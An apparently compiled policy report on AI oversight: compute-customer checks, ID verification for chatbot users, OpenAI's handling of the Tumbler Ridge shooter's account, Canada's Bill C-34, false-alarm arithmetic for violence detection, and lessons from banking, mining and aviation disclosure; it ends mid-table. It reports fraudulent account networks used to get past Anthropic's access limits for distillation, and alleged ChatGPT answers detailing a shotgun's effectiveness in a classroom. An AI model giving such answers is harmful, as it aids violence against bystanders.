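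It is too early to know how well the November rule works. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. That suggests companies are taking it seriously, but not that Chinese developers have lost an equivalent amount of computing power. The incentive to evade the rule is strong. Even before it took effect, black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia B300 chips had reached $2.8 million, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

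### Objections from industry and allied governments

When the bureau first asked for comments on identity checks, in 2021, most commenters worried about the cost. In its 2024 proposal, the bureau said it believed many providers already collected the required data, but commenters had told it that providers collected no uniform set and normally required only an email address and a payment method. Verifying every foreign customer would therefore have been new work for at least some providers.

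The burden could have been especially heavy for small firms. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, are small or medium-sized businesses, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* also describes possible audits and significant civil and criminal penalties. To reduce the burden, the bureau offered to let providers design their own risk-based checks, let US resellers adopt their supplier's program, and exempt companies with good safeguards against abuse.

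Some companies also doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity verification. These objections are strong for cheap servers, which a hacker can rent under a false name and abandon a week later. They are much weaker for a customer spending $100 million, who has to negotiate with the provider anyway and can't easily disappear.

Companies warned that restrictions could drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim take this risk seriously and expect a US scheme to become less effective over time unless other countries adopt similar rules.

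Allied governments also had reasons to object. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance", according to Allison and Triolo. If a French developer rented computing power from Amazon, Amazon would have sent details of the developer's unreleased model to the US government, which could also have ordered Amazon to cut the developer off. Allison and Triolo say France's position may partly reflect the influence of Mistral, a French AI developer, but they expect other US allies to share the concern. They also say the proposal could be challenged in court because it relied on a broad emergency-powers law.

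US officials could reply that the AI reports would affect only a few foreign companies at first. Many leading developers in allied democracies had also voluntarily agreed to share information about training. But a voluntary agreement lets a company choose what to share and doesn't give the US government the power to close the company's account.

Allison and Triolo suggest a better solution, in which developers report to their own governments and those governments share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had filed a report. Part of this system already exists in the EU, where developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. A cloud company could ask a customer for proof of that notice before supplying that much computing power, and would not have to pass details of the model to Washington.

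The November 2026 rule relies more on pressure than on cooperation, threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The pressure may persuade some governments to police their data centers, but it could encourage others to support cloud companies and chipmakers beyond the reach of US law.

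## Identity checks on AI users and reports to the police

Rules for cloud companies reveal little about the people who use finished AI products, because ordinary users never rent thousands of chips. A chatbot company can learn far more, since it can ask users for identification and read what they type. Since 2025, AI companies have asked more users to prove who they are before unlocking riskier capabilities. They have also reported some users to the police over conversations that looked like plans for violence. In the United States and Canada, both practices mostly follow company policy rather than legal requirements.

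### Showing identification to get access

The safety argument for checking identities is that the same AI capability can be useful or dangerous depending on who uses it. BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of finding security flaws at a bank. An AI company might reasonably help a genuine security firm do this, but not an unknown group in North Korea. A model that refuses everyone also blocks the people trying to fix the bank's systems.

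OpenAI started its identity checks with organizations that build its models into their own software. From April 2025, an organization could use some of the most advanced models only after someone submitted a government-issued ID for it, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

In February 2026, OpenAI added a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. When OpenAI's systems flagged a request to its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a cybersecurity risk, they sent it to a less capable model. Security workers could regain full access by proving their identity, and companies could apply on behalf of whole teams. In April, OpenAI gave the users it had vetted most thoroughly access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests.

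Anthropic has similar checks. In April 2026, it began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It also lets security professionals apply to do work that Claude's safeguards would otherwise block. Google's closest equivalents are narrower. Google estimates the ages of its US users and lets adults correct a wrong estimate with an ID or a selfie. It has also offered some research tools first to outside testers who applied.

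An ID confirms a person's name, but not whether they are a defender or an attacker. BlueDot therefore lists further measures, such as asking customers what they intend to do, requiring evidence that they use risky capabilities responsibly, and watching for suspicious patterns. The AI company has to judge this evidence itself, much as a cloud company has to judge a customer's stated purpose.

BlueDot also warns that many people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, so linking conversations to a verified name could expose very sensitive information. People don't need the riskiest capabilities to talk about something like a divorce, which is the main reason to check identity only for those capabilities. A security tester might have to show a passport to get help breaking into a bank's systems, but most users wouldn't need to show any ID.

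### How determined users get around the checks

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't offer in China. It said they did this for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so many of them could have passed for busy customers. The developers used resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

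Most Claude users didn't have to show an ID at the time, so this was not a direct test of photo ID checks, but it illustrates a weakness that such checks share. They establish who opened an account, which may not be who is using it. If a reseller could obtain verified identities for $50 each, 24,000 of them would cost $1.2 million, which a company training a frontier model could easily afford. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for education accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes the fraudsters had used most.

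A lone attacker needs only one account and might get around an identity check by borrowing a relative's. The attacker could also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's permission. The best of these are some months behind the leading closed models, so an identity check delays access to a capability more than it prevents it. The delay can still be useful, because a few months would give software companies time to fix many of the flaws that a new model can find. BlueDot suggests keeping identity checks until society has adapted to a capability.

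### Real-name rules in China

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires services that let people publish information or send messages to obtain their users' real identities. Rules on synthetic media extended this duty to many generative AI services in January 2023. A mobile phone number is enough, because Chinese carriers register numbers to people's IDs. The AI company may know only the number, but the authorities can get the name from the carrier.

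The draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI included its own real-name clause. The final version dropped it, but requires companies that discover users breaking the law to restrict them, keep records and report to the authorities. Since July 2025, a voluntary state service has let people identify themselves with a code that hides their name from the website but not from the state.

These rules cover far more people than OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks, and they also help the government police political speech. Checking identity only for the riskiest capabilities avoids much of that intrusion. But someone who discusses an attack with an ordinary chatbot may never be checked, and the company can then discover the danger only from the conversation.

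### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then fatally shot herself. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. Its automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then assessed whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

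About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio, a Canadian station, that a referral to the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Even then, a referral was optional, since a page on OpenAI's website quoted by CP24 (2026) said the company "may" refer such cases. US and Canadian privacy law generally allows a company to warn the police about a danger to life, but neither country had a general law requiring OpenAI to do so.

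Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. The British Columbia government told 1130 NewsRadio that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the attack, at a meeting scheduled before it, and did not mention the shooter's account. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

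The company detected the conversations and people reviewed them, but nobody told the police. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have learned of some alarming conversations eight months before the attack, but they would still have needed grounds to act.

The model's answers may also have been part of the problem. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes an article alleging that ChatGPT vividly discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is true, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by making the model refuse, without telling anyone who the user was.

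### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered now. She said reviewers had become more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioral experts now helped with difficult cases. She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

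Some of these changes may have come before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". She did not mention any review of accounts it had already banned, and a new standard that applied only to new cases would not have covered this one.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation. OpenAI now says it notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others; the earlier page said only that it might.

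OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown of that figure (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline for it (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It is therefore unclear how large an increase this was or how many of the reports the police found useful. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026), which could answer these questions if it covers outcomes.

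OpenAI announced new limits on the model at the same time. ChatGPT will give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, and the company plans to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. These limits apply even if nobody reports the user.

### Canada's proposed law

Canada has not enacted a duty to report users who may be planning violence. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments in the new year.

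The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. It would not require the company to tell the police.

It would, however, have to give a new Digital Safety Commission any criteria it has for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances of each notification. These filings could not contain personal information, and the public version would leave out the circumstances. The bill would therefore require companies to disclose how they treat their users, but not information about the users themselves. It would also require age restrictions for any pornographic content on regulated services, including chatbots.

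This version of the bill might not have changed what happened before Tumbler Ridge. A user who describes violent scenarios has not necessarily expressed an intention to carry them out, and OpenAI would still have decided whether to call the police. But the bill lets the government add measures by regulation for users who do express such an intention, and these might include a duty to notify the police. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticizes the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations.

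British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

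The province's privacy commissioner is still trying to get OpenAI's policies and details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, which the commissioner requested in February. The Canadian Press reports that the company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has challenged that order in court.

### Duties on therapists and online services

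Lawmakers who want to require AI companies to report dangerous users could borrow from two older duties. One, for therapists, comes from the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her.

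The court ruled that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many US states now impose a similar duty, while others only permit therapists to give a warning. The duty can backfire if patients stop confiding or therapists avoid dangerous patients. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that such duties had increased homicides by about 5%, though that is a single study.

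A therapist also knows more about a patient than a chatbot company knows about a user. The therapist has professional training, can ask questions and may see the patient for months. A reviewer at an AI company may have only some text and no way to tell whether a novelist, an angry teenager or a killer wrote it.

The other duty, under US federal law, is for online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. The law does not require them to search for it. A large service that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. OpenAI says that its reports may include the illegal content and information about the user and the victim, and that NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement.

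OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. That averages about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals the company announced for the third quarter, although several reports can concern one user. A legal duty is easier to apply here than to planned violence, because the material is usually illegal in itself, while a report about planned violence depends on predicting what someone will do.

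| Practice | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|
| Showing an ID for advanced or cybersecurity features at OpenAI and Anthropic | No, it is company policy |
| Identifying users of many AI services in China | Yes |
| Monitoring conversations for planned violence | No general duty in the US or Canada |
| Telling the police about planned violence | No general duty in the US or Canada; Chinese companies must report illegal use they discover |
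| Reporting known child sexual abuse material | Yes in the US, and Canada has a similar law |

### Why most alarms would be false

Planned violence is so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning grave violence. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 planners and about one million harmless users, so the chance that a flagged user is a planner is

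900 / (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100.

Human review can remove many false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, 810 planners and about 10,000 harmless people would remain flagged. But at ten minutes per case, reading the flagged conversations would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than 90 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

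The company could also raise the detector's threshold for flagging a user. Suppose it then caught only half of the planners but wrongly flagged 0.001% of other users.

| Method | Planners reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are correct | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 100 |
| Detector and human review | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% | 190 |
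| Stricter detector alone | 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 500 |
| Stricter detector and human review | 450 | 100 | 82% | 550 |

These numbers are invented, and the last row is probably too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that a strict detector flags are likely to be the most alarming ones, and reviewers would find them harder to dismiss.

A higher threshold for reporting users to the police means that fewer innocent people are reported but more dangerous ones are missed. OpenAI's strict standard for referrals in June 2025 had this effect, and its more flexible criteria should catch more people planning harm but also lead to more reports of innocent people. Human review improves the trade-off because a person can notice context, such as that a user is writing a crime novel. But reviewers can't know facts that the user never typed, and they have to read many harmless people's private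 conversations to rule them out.

The police could add information that the company lacks, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before, which is a reason to refer some uncertain cases. In the second row of the table, however, officers would have to investigate more than 12 harmless people for each planner.

### Arguments for and against a duty to report

Safety advocates' strongest argument is that a company should not be the only judge of whether a threat to the public is serious enough to report. A legal duty to report would apply the same standard to every chatbot, so a dangerous user could not move to a company that never calls the police. Some also want lawmakers to do more than require reporting. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, calls C-34 an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details,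 according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

Civil-liberties groups fear that companies will report too much. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, carries an Epoch Times article on its website, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which argues that companies will treat even C-34's duty to describe their criteria as encouragement to report users. The police could then see private conversations without the judge's permission they would otherwise need. OpenAI's figures suggest that company referrals are already a significant route. It received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, and made more than 200 referrals itself in the following three months.

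Companies have an incentive to report too much. If they fail to report a user who later kills someone, they may face lawsuits and public anger, as OpenAI has, whereas an innocent person who gets a visit from the police may never learn why. A legal penalty for failing to report would strengthen this incentive unless the law also protected companies that reasonably decided not to report.

The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found that Anthropic had given the police users' identifying information over five threats made in Claude conversations, even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The threats were against Anthropic's staff and offices, so the company may have been more willing to report them than it would be to report threats against strangers. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone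 at Anthropic Can*, criticizes Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for its referrals.

C-34's reporting rules would partly address this problem by making companies publicly describe their criteria. The rules would be more useful if companies also had to report how many flagged conversations their staff read and how many referrals the police considered credible. Officials could then see, without learning any user's name, whether a company was closer to the second or fourth row of the table. The bill already lets the government add such requirements by regulation.

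A law could also limit mandatory reports to explicit threats against an identifiable person or place. That would reduce false alarms, but it might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI saw no credible and imminent plan. For less certain cases, C-34's requirement to connect the user with a crisis service does less harm if the alarm is false, because the user is interrupted but doesn't have to explain a private conversation to the police.

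## What disclosure rules achieved in other industries and in earlier AI policy

Reporting laws for AI developers are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Banks, mines and airlines have followed comparable rules for decades, with mixed results. Injuries in US mines fell after Congress made owners repeat their safety records in financial reports. US banks send the government millions of reports about their customers each year, yet officials can't say how much crime those reports prevent. Researchers found that few employers published anything under New York City's disclosure law for AI used in hiring.

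### Millions of bank reports

Banks file two main kinds of report. They file a currency transaction report automatically when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious activity report when they judge that a transaction might involve a crime. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that keeps them in a database for investigators to search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports from banks and other businesses.

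*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that law enforcement used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Fixed compute thresholds for AI also risk becoming too low if they are never adjusted.

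Nobody has an equivalent figure for suspicious activity reports. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks what to send more of. As a rough indication, FinCEN lists about 20,000 reports in 2025 on people under investigation in five FBI programs, including those for financial crime and terrorism, equal to 0.4% of the reports filed that year. The share eventually used must be higher, because other agencies search the database too and a report may become relevant years later. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that police followed up on a median of 4%.

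Anti-money-laundering reports seem better at adding to a case than at starting one. In 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service found at least one report about the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. In the survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of the staff at six federal agencies said they had used the reports in investigations. A government list of large AI computing customers might similarly help officials trace a developer after a warning from elsewhere, but rarely provide the warning itself.

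### Pol's estimate and its critics

The best-known estimate of what the whole anti-money-laundering system achieves is much less favorable. In a 2020 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Ronald Pol calculated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%. Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times what authorities intercept.

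Pol himself warned that the data were "poorly validated" and that his findings could not be definitive, according to the abstract in Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*. Intercepted money is also only one measure of success, and it leaves out launderers who go to prison and criminals who give up because using a bank has become too risky. The costs cover far more than reporting. At 11 US banks that GAO examined, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of compliance spending and reporting for 28%.

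*Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) uses several methods to assess the system and reaches a milder version of Pol's conclusion. Judge and Kashyap call the system expensive and apparently far from effective, but accept that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

Better data could settle part of this dispute. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive, government-wide figures on the outcomes of money-laundering investigations. The Justice Department started work on a shared database, but in 2025 it closed the organization building it. In FinCEN's 2025 user survey, 91% of respondents called the data valuable, but only about 1,400 people answered, and response rates in earlier years ranged from 2% to 10%. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding data needed to evaluate the system.

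AI regulators could avoid this problem with little effort if they started keeping records now. An office that receives a few dozen reports a year can note who read each one and what they did about it.

### Why banks report too much

A bank can face severe penalties for failing to file a report but rarely faces any for filing a useless one. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. If a report costs $50 to file and a missing report could bring a $1 million fine, filing is cheaper on average whenever the chance of the fine exceeds 1 in 20,000, so a sensible bank reports transactions that are almost certainly innocent.

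In a 2011 paper, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts modeled how banks report suspicious transactions. He showed that if fines for failing to report are too high, banks report so much that investigators can no longer pick out the transactions the banks really found suspicious. AI developers would face a similar incentive to over-report under a broad duty to report near misses.

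Two smaller FinCEN programs have clearer results, and both begin with a known suspect or crime. In one, investigators send banks the names of suspects and ask whether those suspects have accounts. In 2025, requests about 6,883 people and organizations produced 64,259 matches. The other helps fraud victims recover stolen transfers by asking foreign governments to freeze the money. It handled 392 referrals that year, and foreign partners froze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million reported. Speed matters in the second program because the money is still in an account and can be frozen, whereas a suspicious activity report may describe money that left long ago.

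Officials could copy the first of these for AI by asking cloud companies about a particular developer instead of collecting data on every large customer, but they would need another way to learn which developer to ask about.

### Mine-safety records that were already public

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in those reports. Anyone could already look up those records on a government website, so the rule made almost no new information public.

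Hans Christensen and three co-authors took advantage of this in a 2017 study, *The real effects of mandated dissemination of non-financial information through financial reports*. They compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not, before and after it took effect. Both groups faced the same federal inspectors, so a general crackdown after the explosion should have affected both. At the mines covered by the rule, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines gave up some output to become safer.

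Mines report their own injuries, so some of the drop could come from mines hiding them. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount.

Old information could have this effect because few people had been looking at it. An investor who would never search a government database mine by mine may read a company's annual report. Christensen and his co-authors found evidence that pressure from the stock market partly explained the effect. Executives, who have the power to pay for repairs, also have to sign the financial reports, which may have brought the citations to their attention.

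California's SB 53 lets developers post their safety information on their own websites, where few investors will look for it. Moving a summary into financial reports would cost listed companies little. But AI developers receive nothing like the citations that inspectors issue to mines, so the summary would mostly repeat what the company says about itself.

### One company's violations and its neighbors' behavior

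Publicity about one company can also make others safer. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties. Its offices generally did so only when the penalty exceeded a regional cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used the cutoff as a natural experiment, comparing what happened around employers with penalties just above and just below it. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that only the first gets a press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers, and injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press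 release did.

The press release gave these neighbors a vivid example of what could happen if inspectors found similar problems at their sites, though it contained no information about the neighbors themselves. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mostly trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who could read the same local news.

For AI, a public finding that one developer had broken its safety framework might likewise influence the others, because the largest developers compete for the same few researchers, some of whom care deeply about safety. However, OSHA publicized violations that its inspectors had already found, whereas a state attorney general would first have to investigate and prove a violation.

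Later analysis sometimes overturns encouraging results like these. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles with reducing hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found that a salmonella outbreak before the grades began explained the apparent improvement. The mine and press-release studies have stronger designs, but each covers only one policy in one country.

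### How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 to prevent a repeat. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

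1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. At least two experienced analysts read the report, and they can call the reporter to ask questions.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes identifying details from the report.
4. NASA alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards. It adds many of the reports to a database that anyone can search.

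The analysts know who the reporter is only until they have found out what happened. People who read the report later learn about the hazard but not who reported it. The reporter's name can be removed because it is needed only for follow-up questions, whereas a report about a suspected money launderer is useless without the suspect's name.

In return for a report, the FAA waives the fine or license suspension for a violation, though it can still record the violation. The reporter must have filed within ten days and committed no other violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The FAA gives up fairly little, since it would never have heard about many of these mistakes otherwise.

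There is good evidence that such protection increases reporting. NASA has received more than two million reports. In Denmark, air traffic controllers could be punished for their mistakes until a 2001 law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the country's air traffic control company, controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and about 980 in the year after.

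The evidence that the reports prevent crashes is weaker. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have also improved, and no study has cleanly separated the effect of reporting from the effects of these changes. NASA also warns that its counts don't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. A rise from 100 to 200 reports could mean that mistakes doubled or that people became more willing to report them.

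This system would be hard to copy for AI. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, so deleting the name from a report keeps the reporter anonymous. If only eight AI developers file reports, competitors could guess which one reported an unusual failure. A safe harbor from penalties would also mainly benefit companies rather than individual workers, and a company might use it to excuse carelessness.

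Few governments have built anything similar. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### New York City's hiring law

The most direct test of mandatory AI disclosure so far is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post the results, and tell applicants about the algorithms.

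For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law covers software whose score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use the same software, and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight has to publish an audit.

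Employers also had reasons not to publish. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. A bad audit could expose the company to a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. In nearly all the posted audits, the selection rate for the less favored group was at least 80% of the rate for the most favored group, which meets a common rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. The software may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

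The number of public audits grew slowly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 from the law's first 16 months. They were very hard to find because the city keeps no central list.

Enforcement depended on complaints, and job seekers can't complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI, according to the comptroller's summary on the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

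Frontier AI laws have less of this problem, because it is easier to establish whether a model meets a compute threshold than how much a score counted in a hiring decision. But they give developers similar discretion over which incidents to report, so when a developer files no report, officials can't tell whether it had no incident or decided that its incident didn't qualify.

### What developers disclose when they have a choice

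Voluntary disclosure by AI companies has recently declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their data, computation, safety tests and the use of their models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall reflects changes in the index. The researchers replaced many questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also notes this limitation. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computation and energy used for its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

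Public scoring can lead companies to disclose more, at least for a while. In 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Most of the 2025 companies submitted reports again, but Anthropic, xAI and four others did not. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

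Companies can also disclose more without making firmer commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so immature science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

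The frameworks' wording explains much of the result. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Under SB 53, a company that promised only to consider a pause can comply by considering one. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The grades are based only on what companies wrote, so they don't measure what companies do.

These grades came out just before SB 53 took effect. Later evidence suggests that companies now publish more about their safety plans while making weaker commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Its reviewers said the documents had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-makers. Axios' *AI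 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Companies may be avoiding promises that the law could enforce, but competition might also explain the change.

### Conditions that made disclosure work

Disclosure changed behavior most clearly when someone other than the company had established the facts and those facts reached people who could penalize the company for them.

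| Case | Who establishes the facts | Who can act on them | What a company or person risks | Volume | Result |
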